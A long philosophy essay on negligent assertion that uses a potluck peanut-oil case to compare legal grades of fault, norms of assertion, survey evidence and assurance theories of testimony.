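# Negligent assertion: whether careless speech wrongs the hearer without intent to mislead

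## What is a negligent assertion?

A person makes a negligent assertion when she states something as fact without taking as much care over her evidence as the situation requires, but doesn't intend to mislead anyone or notice the risk that she might. A liar, by contrast, disbelieves what she says. Negligent assertion is probably much more common than lying. People do it when they give directions in a town they half remember, or pass on a remedy that a friend swears by. Philosophers of language ask whether such speech breaks a rule that governs assertion. Moral philosophers ask whether it wrongs the hearer, and courts decide when someone who relied on a careless statement may recover his losses. The same questions now arise about AI assistants, which can be confidently wrong when nobody meant to mislead the user.

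Thorian Harris's *The Wrong of Bullshit* (2023) describes a departmental potluck where someone asks whether a dish contains peanut oil. The person serving takes the question for small talk, has no idea that anyone might be allergic, and says "no" without knowing or caring whether that is right. The dish does contain peanut oil, and the questioner ends up in hospital. Harris uses the case in a theory of bullshit (speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true) and holds the speaker morally culpable. Small changes to the story change what, if anything, is wrong with the answer. In each version below, a guest asks a woman at the table whether the dish contains peanut oil, and she answers "no".

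1. She lies. She knows that the dish contains peanut oil and wants him to believe that it does not.
2. She does not know, and she does not care whether her answer is true.
3. She assumes that her answer is true and never thinks to check.
4. She read the label on the cook's bottle of oil, but the manufacturer had misprinted it.
5. She did not check, exactly as in version 3, but the dish contains no peanut oil and her answer is true.

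The guest eats in all five versions and falls ill in all but version 5, where he has a pleasant evening. Version 1 is a plain lie, added for comparison. Versions 2 to 5 adapt or extend Harris's case, and version 2 is the closest to it. Version 3 is the central case. The woman is sincere, bears the guest no ill will, and would be horrified to learn that he fell ill because of her answer.

### Assertion, telling and grounds

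The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case, and lists sharing information and coordinating action among its uses. Even the one-word reply "no" to the guest's question asserts that the dish contains no peanut oil. Had she said "I don't think so, but ask the cook", she would have asserted only something about her own opinion, and the guest would presumably have gone to find the cook. A careful speaker who lacks evidence for a claim can usually make a weaker one that she can support, rather than say nothing.

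Telling is narrower than asserting. A speaker tells someone something when she addresses the assertion to him and invites him to take her word for it. Suppose the woman remarks to her neighbour that there is no peanut oil in the food, and the guest overhears from across the table. She has made an assertion, but she has not told the guest anything. In all five versions she does tell him, because he asks and she answers, and he picks up his fork because he takes her word for it. If the guest's complaint rests on the fact that she invited him to rely on her, an eavesdropper who eats the same dish may have a weaker complaint or none.

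A speaker's grounds are her evidence or other justification for what she says. In version 4 the grounds are good, since a label is ordinarily reliable evidence of what is in a bottle. In version 3 she has at most a vague idea that people cook with something else. Good grounds do not guarantee truth, as the misprint shows, and in version 5 her answer is true though she has almost no grounds for it. Grounds also differ from care. The cook who poured the oil herself could answer without checking, and nobody would call her careless, because she already has the grounds that checking would have given her.

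The definition of negligent assertion therefore does not mention falsehood. Whether an assertion is negligent depends on the speaker's relation to her grounds when she spoke, so version 5 is as much a negligent assertion as version 3. Whether the guest in version 5 has anything to complain about is a separate, contested question.

### Four grades of fault

Criminal lawyers have more exact terms than most philosophers for a person's state of mind when she caused harm. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute drafted as a template for US state legislatures, recognises four mental states: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, these are in order from most to least culpable, and the drafters wanted them to replace older words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning.

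Under the Code, a person causes a result purposely when causing it is her conscious object, and knowingly when she is aware that it is practically certain to follow. She is reckless when she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligent when she should be aware of such a risk but is not. Recklessness and negligence involve the same degree of risk and differ in whether she is aware of it.

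The Code also assigns fault separately to each element of an offence, which is useful for analysing speech. When the woman says "no", at least two things can go wrong. The answer may be false, and the guest may fall ill. Her state of mind can be different for each.

| Version | Fault about the answer's truth | Fault about the guest's illness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She lies | Purpose | Anything from purpose down to negligence |
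| 2. She does not care | Recklessness | Recklessness, or negligence if an allergy never occurs to her |
| 3. She never thinks to check | Negligence | Negligence |
| 4. She trusts a misprinted label | None | None |
| 5. She does not check, and is right | Negligence | Negligence, though he does not fall ill |

The case in the first row is possible because a liar need not want to put anyone in hospital. She may be guarding a family recipe and never think about allergies. She then means the guest to believe something false but is at most negligent about his health.

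Harris's own speaker is also reckless in one respect and negligent in another. He knows that he has no idea whether the dish contains peanut oil, so he is reckless about the truth, but he is only negligent about the injury, because he does not realise that anyone could be allergic. A defence lawyer might dispute even that he is reckless about the truth. The Code judges recklessness by the circumstances known to the actor, and he takes the question for idle chatter, so a wrong answer seems to put nothing at stake. A simpler test is enough for classifying speech. An assertion is reckless if the speaker knows that her grounds may be inadequate and speaks anyway. By that test, the speaker at the potluck is clearly reckless.

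Version 4 does not reach the lowest grade on the scale. Under the Code, a belief is reasonable when the person is neither reckless nor negligent in holding it, so a belief taken from a printed label is reasonable unless she had some reason to distrust the label. Version 5 gets the same grade as version 3 because the grades measure her attention to a risk, and she was no more attentive in version 5, although a prosecutor would still have no injury to charge her with.

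The criminal law's definition of negligence needs adjusting to fit ordinary talk. It requires the failure to perceive a risk to be a "gross deviation" from what a reasonable person would have noticed, presumably because punishment may follow. Under the definition in *Black's Law Dictionary*, which Harris quotes, failing to do what a reasonable person would have done is enough. Version 3 may well be negligent in this milder sense, which is the one meant by "the care that the situation called for", without coming near a crime.

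The other adjustment concerns whether negligence is a state of mind. Harris thinks it is not. In his example, a roofing contractor throws material down into a busy street without looking for pedestrians. She may be inexperienced, lazy, unimaginative or malicious, but on his account she is negligent in every case because she did not look. By that reasoning, versions 2 and 3 are both negligent. The Code would distinguish them by awareness, though it too lets proof of recklessness stand in for proof of negligence. The dispute is partly about how to use the word "negligence", but the distinction between the two versions is worth keeping. A woman who knows she is guessing can easily say so, whereas the woman in version 3 does not see that there is anything to say, and it is much less obvious how to blame her for that.

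### Harm, wrong and blame

"Does a negligent assertion harm the hearer?" contains three questions: whether the hearer is worse off, whether the speaker broke a duty to him, and whether she is to blame.

The first is about harm. On the account that the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gives in *Harm and Self-Interest*, a person is harmed when someone thwarts one of his interests. He has an interest in something when he has a stake in it, meaning that he stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. Disappointment alone does not count. A football fan with no money on the match may be miserable when his team loses, but ordinarily he has lost nothing of his own. Health is one of Feinberg's clearest examples of a stake, so the guest who falls ill is harmed. The harm is the same in versions 1 to 4, because his reaction to the peanut oil does not depend on what the woman was thinking. In version 5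 his health is intact, so any loss would have to be a loss to him as a believer, such as feeling confident without good reason.

Harm is easily confused with wrong, partly because people often use the word "harm" for both. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) distinguishes setting back someone's interests from violating his rights, and for the purposes of criminal law he uses "harm" only for setbacks that also violate rights. Outside criminal law, the two are better kept apart. Dunne and Kotsonis (2024), in *Carving at the Joints*, an article on epistemic injustice (unfairness to people as knowers), give an example of each without the other. In the first, borrowed from Feinberg, a trespasser crosses someone's land without damaging anything. He wrongs the owner, even if the owner never finds out, but does not harm him. In the second, a restaurant opens near a competitor and drives it out of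 business by serving better food at fairer prices. The competitor's owner is seriously harmed but has not been wronged.

Version 4 resembles the restaurant case because the guest gets sick even though the speaker seems to have done everything he could ask of her. If the guest in version 5 has a complaint, it resembles the landowner's. Feinberg regards harmless wrongs as rare, and harms that wrong nobody as more common. That puts some burden of proof on anyone who thinks a careless but true answer wrongs the person who hears it. The landowner can cite a property right, and the guest needs a comparable basis for complaint.

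He needs a directed duty, which is a duty owed to a particular person. De Kenessey (2019) gives two examples. If you are drowning and I have a life preserver, I have an obligation to you to throw it. If I stamp on your sand castle for fun, I have wronged you as well as done wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights ties such duties to claims: one person has a claim that another do something if and only if the other has a duty to that person to do it. For example, an employer has a duty to her employee to pay his wages. Valentini (2023), in *Rethinking moral claim rights*, notes that standard usage treats claim rights, directed duties and duties owed to others as the same thing. Philosophers still disagree about what makes a duty owed to a particular person.

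According to *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, when someone breaches a duty, the person who was owed it should receive the apology and redress, and has the power to forgive. This seems right in the dinner-table case. Everyone present may think badly of the woman who said "no", but if she apologises only to the host, she has apologised to the wrong person, and the host cannot forgive her on the guest's behalf.

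According to a review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars recommend recent work, the philosopher Nicolas Cornell rejects the view that only the holder of a right can be wronged. He thinks an injury caused by wrongful conduct can be enough to give someone standing to complain. Suppose the guest repeats the answer to his allergic sister, and she eats the dish instead of him. On the usual view, she has a complaint of her own only if the woman's duty extended to her. Cornell's view would allow her a complaint even if it did not, provided the careless answer was wrongful in the first place. The guest's own complaint does not depend on Cornell's view, because he asked the question and received the answer himself.

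The third question, about blame, can have a different answer from the second. Gardner (2005), in *Wrongs and Faults*, distinguishes breaching a duty from acting without justification, and illustrates the difference with a 1910 American case, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* In a violent storm, a captain kept his ship tied to another man's pier without permission, which saved the ship and its crew but damaged the pier. On Gardner's reading, the captain had ample justification but still breached a duty to the pier's owner, who was therefore entitled to damages. Dunne and Kotsonis define a wrong more strictly, as the violation of an "all-things-considered" duty, which would seem to imply that the pier's owner was not wronged. Gardner's wider definition is more useful for careless speech because it leaves open whether someone can wrong another person without deserving blame. Gardner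 also allows for breaches that reflect no fault in the person at all, and his extreme example is Oedipus.

Whether version 4 is a very small case of that kind depends on what the woman owed the guest when she answered him. If she owed him a true answer, she breaks that duty blamelessly in version 4 and keeps it by luck in version 5. If she owed him a careful answer, she keeps the duty in version 4 and breaks it in version 5, although nothing bad happens. In version 3 her answer is both false and careless, so she breaks either duty. Anyone who denies that she wronged him in version 3 must hold that she owed him neither truth nor care, or that a breach does not count when the person committing it is unaware of it.

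## Does speaking without grounds break a rule of assertion?

Whether the woman at the potluck owed her guest a true answer or a careful one resembles a question that philosophers of language have argued over for thirty years. They ask what rule, if any, governs assertion itself. Timothy Williamson started the modern debate in 1996 by comparing assertion to a game. Anyone who moves a bishop in chess is thereby subject to the rule that bishops move diagonally. On Williamson's view, anyone who asserts something is likewise subject to a rule about what she may assert, and this rule does not derive from morality, prudence or good manners. There are four main proposals for what the rule requires:

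- **Knowledge** (Williamson): assert only what you know.
- **Truth** (Matthew Weiner): assert only what is true.
- **Rational credibility** (Igor Douven): assert only what is rationally credible to you.
- **Reasonableness** (Jennifer Lackey): assert only what it is reasonable for you to believe.

Kent Bach defends a more lenient rule, which requires only that a speaker believe what she asserts. That rule is little more than a ban on lying.

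As Kvanvig points out in *Norms of Assertion*, all sides accept that someone may break the rule if a life is at stake.

### Lottery tickets and "I don't know that"

Greenberg, in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion*, sets out Williamson's case for the knowledge rule, which rests on three observations about what people can properly say. Suppose your ticket in a very large lottery has lost, but nobody has announced the result. If you say flatly "My ticket did not win", you seem to be overstepping, although your statement is true and was very likely to be. You have kept the truth rule, so it cannot explain what seems wrong, but the knowledge rule can, provided that nobody can know something from statistics alone.

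The lottery is also a problem for Douven and Lackey. A printed label is probably wrong more often than a lottery ticket wins, yet people readily assert what they have read on a label. Someone who thinks that good grounds are enough for assertion must either explain why the very long odds against a ticket are not good enough grounds for saying that it lost, or deny that saying so is wrong.

Williamson's next argument concerns sentences of the form "p, but I don't know that p". The woman might say, "There's no peanut oil in this, but I don't know that there isn't." To know the whole sentence, she would have to know both halves. If she knew the first half, the second would be false, and nobody can know something false. So she can never know the whole sentence, and under the knowledge rule she can never properly assert it. But the sentence may well be true, and she may even have good evidence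 for it, as the ticket-holder has for "My ticket lost, but I don't know that it did". The truth rule therefore doesn't explain why the sentence sounds odd.

The last observation is that "How do you know?" is a normal reply to an assertion, which suggests that hearers expect speakers to know what they assert. According to Reuter and Brössel (2018), in *No Knowledge Required*, Douven replies that the question is just the usual way of asking for someone's reasons, and that people phrase it in terms of knowledge because a person with good reasons for a belief generally does know, or at least thinks she does. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) notes that many authors find all three arguments unconvincing.

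### A teacher who does not believe what she teaches

In Lackey's best-known example, a speaker has grounds for a claim but does not believe it. Stella is a creationist teacher who rejects evolutionary theory because of her Christian faith. She admits that the evidence supports the theory, and she thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports, so she tells her biology class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey regards this assertion as proper. Stella does not believe what she asserts, and so does not know it, since knowledge requires belief. If Lackey is right, the knowledge rule and the belief rule are both too strict. Lackey's own rule allows the assertion because it requires that the claim be reasonable for Stella to believe, whether or not she believes it.

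Greenberg doubts that the example shows so much. Stella may be speaking properly mainly because she is doing her duty as a teacher, rather than because of her evidence. The objection is fair, and Lackey invites it by mentioning Stella's sense of duty. Still, her pupils seem to have nothing to complain about, since they got the best-supported account of human origins. The woman at the potluck who never thinks to check is Stella's opposite, because she believes what she says but lacks grounds for it. If a hearer mainly needs the speaker's grounds, her sincerity does little for him.

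### The rules at the potluck

The table shows which rules the woman breaks by answering "no". Douven's and Lackey's rules share a column because they give the same results here. In version 2 she has no belief either way.

| Version | Knowledge | Truth | Credible or reasonable to believe | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. She lies | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
| 2. She does not care | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
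| 3. She never thinks to check | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps |
| 4. She trusts a misprinted label | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps | Keeps |
| 5. She does not check, and is right | Breaks | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps |

In version 3 she breaks every rule except the belief rule. But her carelessness isn't why she breaks the truth rule, since she also breaks it in version 4 but not in version 5. Only Douven's and Lackey's rules sort the versions by the quality of her grounds.

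The woman breaks the knowledge rule in all five versions, a verdict that seems too crude. Some defenders of the rule, including Keith DeRose, therefore distinguish following it from doing what is reasonable in light of it. In version 4 the woman has every reason to think she knows, so she breaks the rule reasonably. In versions 3 and 5 she has no such excuse. With this distinction, the knowledge rule finds fault in much the same cases as the rules about grounds. The remaining dispute is whether the woman with the misprinted label did something wrong but has an excuse, or did nothing wrong.

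Long before this debate, Augustine wrote that a man who thinks he knows what he does not know isn't lying, but is "not without fault", even if what he says is true (quoted in Kneer and Marsili, *The truth about assertion and retraction*).

### What people say about false and careless claims

Several philosophers have tried to settle the matter by asking ordinary speakers. Turri, in *The test of truth*, began this work with a story close to the misprinted label. Maria collects watches and keeps an inventory that she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she owns a 1990 Rolex Submariner. She checks the inventory, which lists one. Some participants read that the inventory was right, and others that it was wrong. Of those who read that it was wrong, roughly three quarters said Maria should not tell her guest that she has the watch, as a truth or knowledge rule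 predicts.

Reuter and Brössel suspected that two features of the experiment explained this result. The story reminds readers that the inventory is fallible, which may make Maria seem careless for trusting it. The word "should" is also ambiguous. In one sense, Maria should avoid saying something false because it would defeat her purpose, even if no rule forbids it. They gave 213 people versions of the story in which Maria consults a faulty database and then tells her guest that she has the watch. With the reminder and the word "should", 18.5% approved of the false claim. This rose to 62.5% when they removed only the reminder, to 76.9% when they instead asked whether Maria was "permitted" to say it, and to 87.8% with both changes.

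They then compared a false assertion made on good grounds with a true one made without them, using 87 participants. In one story, Maria says that her Rolex is in her safe, where she recently saw it, but a burglar has taken it. About 91% thought she was permitted to say so. In the other story, she has forgotten that she owns the watch and says that it is not in the safe, which is true only because of the burglar. Only 26% thought this permissible, 49% did not, and the rest were unsure. In a similar pair of stories about a costume party, 81% thought the first assertion permissible and 17% the second.

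The forgetful Maria doesn't quite match version 5, because she has seen the watch in her safe and so has evidence against what she says, while the woman at the potluck has hardly any evidence either way. Given the result, many people would probably fault the woman's lucky answer, but the share of undecided participants suggests they would do so less confidently than they fault a careless falsehood.

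Turri replied in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*. He returned to his original wording, registered his plan in advance, and analysed answers from 210 people. This time the reminder about fallibility made no difference. Only 18.8% said that Maria should make the claim when it was false, against 92.7% when it was true. Turri also objected that Reuter and Brössel had altered the story in more ways than they acknowledged, for instance by adding that the fault was "unbeknownst to Maria". He added that their two burglar stories differ in so many respects that nobody can tell which difference produces the result. These are good criticisms, but he again asked what Maria *should* say, so his experiment does not test the larger effect that Reuter and Brössel found when they asked what she was permitted to say.

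He maintains that he had already dealt with the ambiguity of "should" in earlier experiments. Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, disagree. They found that most people interpret a question about what someone should say as a question about what is in her interest. When they reworded the question to prevent this, people's judgements overwhelmingly fitted rules that permit saying something false if it is well supported.

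*Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021) provides the broadest evidence, with 1,091 people recruited across the three countries. In the first study, Bob has good reason to believe that his colleague Jill drives an American car, but she has switched to a German one. Asked whether Bob should say she drives an American car, 80% of the Americans, 75% of the Germans and 83% of the Japanese said yes. In the second study, an elderly woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he says gate 24. The table gives the share who thought he could properly say this.

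| What Carlos has to go on | United States | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| He finds the flight on the departure list | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| He cannot find it on the list and has a hunch | 12% | 7% | 2% |

*The norm of assertion* (Kneer, 2018) reports an earlier American version of the same experiment. Among those who read about the hunch, 85% agreed that Carlos believed what he said, but only 16% found it proper for him to say it. This is strong evidence against the belief rule.

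The results about Bob are harder to interpret. In *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*, Turri tested a similar story on 185 people, varying whether Jill still drove an American car and which answers people could choose. When she no longer drove one, 93% of those choosing between "should" and "should not" chose "should", but only 22% of those choosing between "actually should" and "only thinks he should" chose "actually should". People's verdicts on the same falsehood evidently depend on whether the question steers them towards Bob's point of view or towards the facts he is missing. Kneer's study in three countries used a plain yes-or-no question, so his figures presumably reflect Bob's point of view.

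Some of the disagreement may therefore be about two different judgements: whether a claim was reasonable given the speaker's evidence, and whether the speaker should have made it given all the facts. Kneer and Marsili come close to this distinction when they suggest that truth is a standard for an assertion's success and not for its permissibility. Turri thinks the knowledge rule has exceptions, and he says that people distinguish assertions that someone should not have made from assertions that she deserves blame for.

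The knowledge rule is also hard to test by survey because people may use "know" for false beliefs. In a study summarised on The Experimental Philosophy Blog, more than half of the participants were willing to say that someone "knew" a false claim if she believed it strongly enough. If people do use the word this way, a survey showing that they expect speakers to know what they assert would not show that they expect it to be true.

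The evidence on careless claims is more one-sided, since hardly anyone in any country defended Carlos's hunch. But Carlos knows that he could not find the flight, which makes him closer to reckless than negligent. The only speakers in these stories who don't notice that they lack grounds are those who forget what they once knew, and participants disagreed more about them.

### What assertion is for

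Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion hold, in Seal's (2026) summary, that the characteristic function of assertion is to produce knowledge in hearers, and that an assertion is permissible if it is disposed to do that under normal conditions. An assertion can therefore fail to produce knowledge on a given occasion without being improper. An answer taken from a label would usually pass knowledge on, so the woman in version 4 has a good defence. In versions 3 and 5 she has no knowledge to pass on, even when she happens to be right.

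At a conference in July 2026, Seal argued that the view permits too much. Sometimes a speaker could give her hearer knowledge that would prevent an inquiry from finding out what it was set up to find out. A blinded drug trial seems to be the kind of case Seal has in mind. If a colleague tells the assessor which patients received the drug, the assessor learns something, but his assessments can no longer show what the trial was meant to show. Seal holds that such assertions are improper on epistemic grounds, not merely because keeping a secret would be useful.

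If this is right, an assertion can produce knowledge and still be improper. But the objection does not help a careless speaker, because it concerns people who have knowledge they should keep to themselves, and she does not have the knowledge in the first place.

### Do we need a special rule at all?

Greenberg thinks the whole debate rests on a mistake. People do criticise badly grounded assertions, but they criticise badly grounded actions of every kind. His example is Theresa May, who called an early British election in 2017 and lost her majority. One could object to her aim, or to her having too little evidence that she would gain seats. The second objection is about evidence, but it is still a criticism of what she did. Greenberg concludes that there is a general norm against acting on epistemically faulty beliefs, and that a sincere speaker who asserts something acts on her belief in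 it. If you tell a tourist that the station is round the corner without good reason to think so, you break that norm, and we don't need a special rule of assertion to explain what you did wrong.

On this view, the debate over knowledge, truth and justification would remain, but as a debate about what makes a belief too faulty to act on, and Greenberg doesn't take a side.

A case from Jessica Brown looks like a counterexample. Sally has checked the timetable and believes the next train is an express. That is good enough for her to board it, since a slow train would only be a nuisance. Then a stranger tells her it is crucial that he catch an express, and she no longer seems entitled to tell him flatly that this is one. Brown infers that assertion and action have different standards. Greenberg replies that boarding the train and answering the stranger are two different actions, and more is at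 stake in the answer. This seems right, and it fits the potluck case. A woman with no allergies may eat the dish on a vague assumption about what people cook with, but the same assumption is a poor basis for telling someone else that the dish contains no peanut oil.

Simion objects that a norm against acting on faulty beliefs is no more epistemic than a norm against dancing to songs you don't know, since both merely mention something epistemic. Greenberg is content with a norm of that kind, because it is all he needs to explain why people find certain assertions wrong.

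Greenberg's account covers less than Williamson's, since it applies only to sincere speakers. He counts this as an advantage for lies, where "you shouldn't have said that if you didn't know it" does sound beside the point. The restriction fits version 2 less well. A woman who doesn't care whether her answer is true has no belief to act on, but "you didn't know that" is exactly what one would want to say to her. The account works well for version 3, where she sincerely assumes that she is right, and Greenberg describes such assertions as careless or negligent.

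### From breaking a rule to wronging a person

Even if the woman in version 3 broke a rule of assertion, she did not necessarily wrong the guest. Someone practising chess alone who slides a bishop straight up the board has made an illegal move, but nobody has a complaint. In a match, her opponent would have one, but only because the two of them agreed to play by the rules. *Assertion and Its Many Norms* treats a speaker who violates a norm of assertion as practically irrational, which is a criticism of the speaker and gives no one else a grievance.

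Frank Hindriks argued that one must believe only what one knows and must assert only what one believes, so one must assert only what one knows. In *Deriving the Norm of Assertion*, Ball objects that "must" changes its meaning between the premises. The first "must" is about good believing and the second is about moral honesty, so the conclusion does not follow in either sense. Anyone who argues directly from "she broke the rule of assertion" to "she wronged him" makes a similar mistake.

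Kelp and Simion judge assertions by what they do for hearers, but this doesn't show that a faulty assertion wrongs the hearer, since a thing can fail in its function without wronging anybody, as a weak heart does. Turri regards the knowledge rule as one that people enforce on each other to keep communication trustworthy. A speaker who breaks it lets down everyone who depends on the practice, but it remains to be shown that she owes anything to the guest in particular. One promising reply is that he relied on her keeping the rule when he began to eat, but his complaint would then rest on his reliance, and the rule would only explain why it was reasonable for him to rely on her.

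Greenberg's norm has the same limitation, because it forbids acting on faulty beliefs but doesn't specify to whom the care is owed. However, he points out that if I promise to make you dinner and then don't, you have more right to complain than if I had merely said that I would. This is because I grant you that right in promising, not because promising requires better evidence about my plans. If something similar happens when a speaker answers a question, the guest's right to complain would come from what the woman did in answering him, not from a rule about evidence.

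Two accounts do explain the fault in terms of the hearer. One is Peter Pagin's, which Greenberg discusses and rejects. Pagin holds that badly grounded assertions violate a moral norm against misleading hearers. A speaker who asserts something represents herself as knowing it, so if she does not know it, she misleads her hearer. Greenberg objects that this turns an epistemic fault into a moral one, but that is an advantage when the question is whether the guest has been wronged. Pagin's norm would give the guest a complaint even in version 5, where he is right about the peanut oil but wrong to think that the speaker knew. But in versions 3 and 5 the speaker thinks she knows, so the norm applies to her only if it covers people who mislead without meaning to.

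Hinchman, in *Assertion and Testimony*, treats a bare assertion as a telling with the addressee taken away, whereas most people would think of telling as assertion with an addressee added. He concludes that you should assert something only when you could give a possible addressee warrant, meaning justification, for believing you. A speaker who tells a hearer something offers him that warrant personally, much as an adviser or a promisor offers him a reason to rely on her. The woman in versions 3 and 5 has no warrant to offer. If her "no" also made her answerable to the guest for its truth, he has the basis for complaint that a rule of assertion alone cannot supply.

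## What does a speaker owe the person she tells something?

J. L. Austin thought that a speaker could become answerable to someone simply by telling him something. In "Other Minds" (1946), he compares saying "I know" with making a promise. If I promise you something, you may rely on it and make promises to others on the strength of it. Likewise, Austin thinks, if I say "I know" to you, you may say that you know too, at second hand. And "if I say it lightly, I may be responsible for getting you into trouble".

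The guest at the potluck will want to say much the same thing to the woman who told him the dish contained no peanut oil. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, agrees with Austin but begins with a good argument against him. The guest has no idea how the woman reached her answer. If her "no" gives him a reason to eat, that seems to be because he also believes that people in her position usually get such things right. He can't have learned that by taking her word for it, because that would be circular. So his belief rests on his own estimate of her reliability, and she is responsible for his trouble only in the sense that she caused it.

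Austin's defenders usually reply with some form of assurance theory. On this theory, a speaker who tells a hearer something accepts responsibility to him for its truth. By accepting that responsibility, she can give him a reason to believe her that isn't evidence of her reliability.

### Hinchman's invitation to trust

According to Hinchman, when a speaker merely asserts something in someone's presence, she gives him evidence, and he is responsible for what he concludes from it. When she tells him something, she invites him to trust her and takes on part of that responsibility.

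He supports the distinction with an example. A woman sees a man who looks as if he needs to know the time, and she tells him that it is noon. The man has no particular reason to doubt her, such as having seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, but he doesn't treat her word as any reason to think that it is noon. She may reasonably feel slighted. If he had only overheard her telling someone else the time, the same reaction need not have slighted her, because she wasn't telling him anything.

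Hinchman's definition of sincere telling, which he labels (T), describes what she offers. A speaker tells a hearer something if and only if he recognises that, in asserting it, she intends

- that he gain access to an entitlement to believe it, though other evidence might defeat that entitlement;
- that he recognise this intention; and
- that he gain the access as a direct result of recognising it.

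(T) does not require the hearer to trust the speaker. The entitlement becomes available to him once he understands what she is doing, but he acquires it only if he accepts the invitation. If he refuses, she has still told him, much as a host has still invited a guest who declines.

The hearer takes a risk too, because his trust may turn out to be unreasonable. Suppose the guest's wife asks how he can be so sure about the peanut oil. He may then ask the woman who told him for a reason. If she has none, she is open to criticism for asserting something she can't support, and the guest can also complain that she has, in Hinchman's words, "culpably misled" him. She need not say much in her defence. If she had told him it was raining, "I just looked" would usually be enough.

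On this account, the woman owed the guest a reason for her answer, and a speaker can have a good reason for a false answer. So the guest has a complaint in version 3, where she never thought to check and has no real reason to give, but not in version 4, where she can say that she read the label. His complaint doesn't depend on whether she noticed that she lacked a reason. Hinchman calls such a speaker culpable without arguing for it separately, and someone who thinks that culpability requires awareness could accept the rest of his account.

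Speakers can also avoid taking on this responsibility. For example, Stephen wants Anna to realise that she was cruel to her mother, but telling her so would start a row. On the way back from her parents' house, he instead muses aloud, as gently as he can, that some of her remarks seemed a bit cruel. If this works, Anna treats the remark as something she has overheard. She may come to believe it, but she can't demand that he back it up. Other speakers avoid the responsibility openly. Someone who corrects a friend's mistake, then says "don't take my word for it" and names a book to look in, still asserts the correction but, in Hinchman's sense, no longer tells it to the friend.

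The open method seems a fair way to limit what one owes. If the woman had said "No, but don't take my word for it, look at the bottle", a guest who didn't look could hardly complain that she had misled him. Stephen's method is more troubling. Suppose the woman has no idea whether the dish contains peanut oil, but she wants the guest to try it and murmurs, as if to herself, that at least this one has none. It is hard to believe that she owes him less care because she pretended not to be talking to him. Hinchman can reply that the guest lacks only the complaint specific to someone she addressed, but any other complaint he has would then need a different explanation.

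### Moran and accountability for the truth

Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, also treats telling as giving an assurance, and he builds on a distinction of Paul Grice's. Faulkner (2020), in *Testimony and Trust*, retells Grice's example. I show Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. The photograph is evidence, and Mr X would have learned as much if he had found it lying around. If I draw the scene instead, the drawing proves nothing by itself. Mr X learns something from it only if he sees what I want him to believe and treats my intention as a reason to believe it. But people don't ordinarily treat another person's wishes as a reason to comply with them. Moran's explanation is that when a speaker tells someone something, he freely takes responsibility for that person's believing truly, and "presents himself as accountable for the truth of what he says".

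For Moran, the hearer's reason comes from what the speaker does in speaking, whereas for Hinchman it also depends on the hearer's trust. More important at the potluck, Hinchman requires the speaker to be able to give a reason for what she says, while Moran makes her answerable for its truth. In version 4 the woman has good reason to believe her answer, though it is false, so she meets Hinchman's requirement. On Moran's wording she is still accountable to the guest, even if nobody would blame her. Perhaps she owes him an apology, or a lift to the hospital. Many people in her position would feel that they did, but they would probably feel much the same if they had silently handed him the misprinted bottle. Handing him the bottle involves no assurance, so the feeling is weak evidence for Moran's view.

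Moran holds that a speaker must take on this responsibility consciously. The woman in version 3 meets this condition even though she doesn't notice that she lacks grounds, because she knows that she is answering a question, and answering is how she takes responsibility. Similarly, someone who promises to come on Tuesday, forgetting that she will be abroad, has still promised. According to Faulkner, a liar only pretends to take responsibility for the truth of what the hearer comes to believe, whereas a sincere speaker who doesn't know the answer takes on a responsibility that she can't meet, like someone who sincerely promises money she doesn't have.

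It is less clear how much an assurance commits the speaker to. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, discusses an example from Krista Lawlor that resembles the potluck. Henrik wonders whether the leftovers in the fridge are still edible, and Serena assures him that they are. On Lawlor's account, Serena guarantees her answer against every reasonable alternative and means to settle the question. By contrast, a committee chair who says that a stimulus package will reduce unemployment expects disagreement, so he merely asserts it. Nickel adds that students answering exam questions, however confident, don't generally expect anyone to rely on their answers.

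Nickel then imagines that Henrik has a device that reads Serena's thoughts and shows him that she believes the leftovers are edible. But Henrik may have had food poisoning recently, and may want better evidence than would satisfy her. If she instead tells him they are edible, she can adjust her answer to his standards. Nickel, following a later paper of Hinchman's, treats this adjustment as part of what she takes responsibility for.

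The woman at the potluck might use this in her defence and say she took the question for small talk and answered it accordingly. But the guest heard a flat "no" and couldn't tell that she was applying a lower standard than his. If telling someone something includes adjusting to what he needs to know, she should at least have wondered why he was asking.

### Duties that do not depend on an assurance

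In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon treats the duty to keep promises as one of several duties about the expectations we create in other people, rather than as one that depends on a special social practice. Another of these duties, the principle of due care, requires us to take care not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations about what we will do, if we have good reason to believe that they would suffer significant loss by relying on them. If I chat about driving to the airport on Friday in a way that makes you think you needn't book a taxi, I haven't promised anything, but I may still have been careless towards you.

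The principle concerns what the speaker will do, so it doesn't cover the peanut oil case as it stands. Applying it to careless statements of fact means extending it from expectations about her conduct to beliefs about how things are. Scanlon's general approach to wrongness supports the extension. On the version in Crawford's *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition* (2021), I wrong someone when I can't justify my treatment of her to her, because she could reasonably reject principles that would permit it. Crawford applies this test to hearers who disbelieve a speaker out of prejudice, but it also applies to how speakers treat hearers. A guest with an allergy could reasonably reject a principle that let people answer questions about ingredients without any care, since it might endanger his health just to save them the trouble of saying "I don't know".

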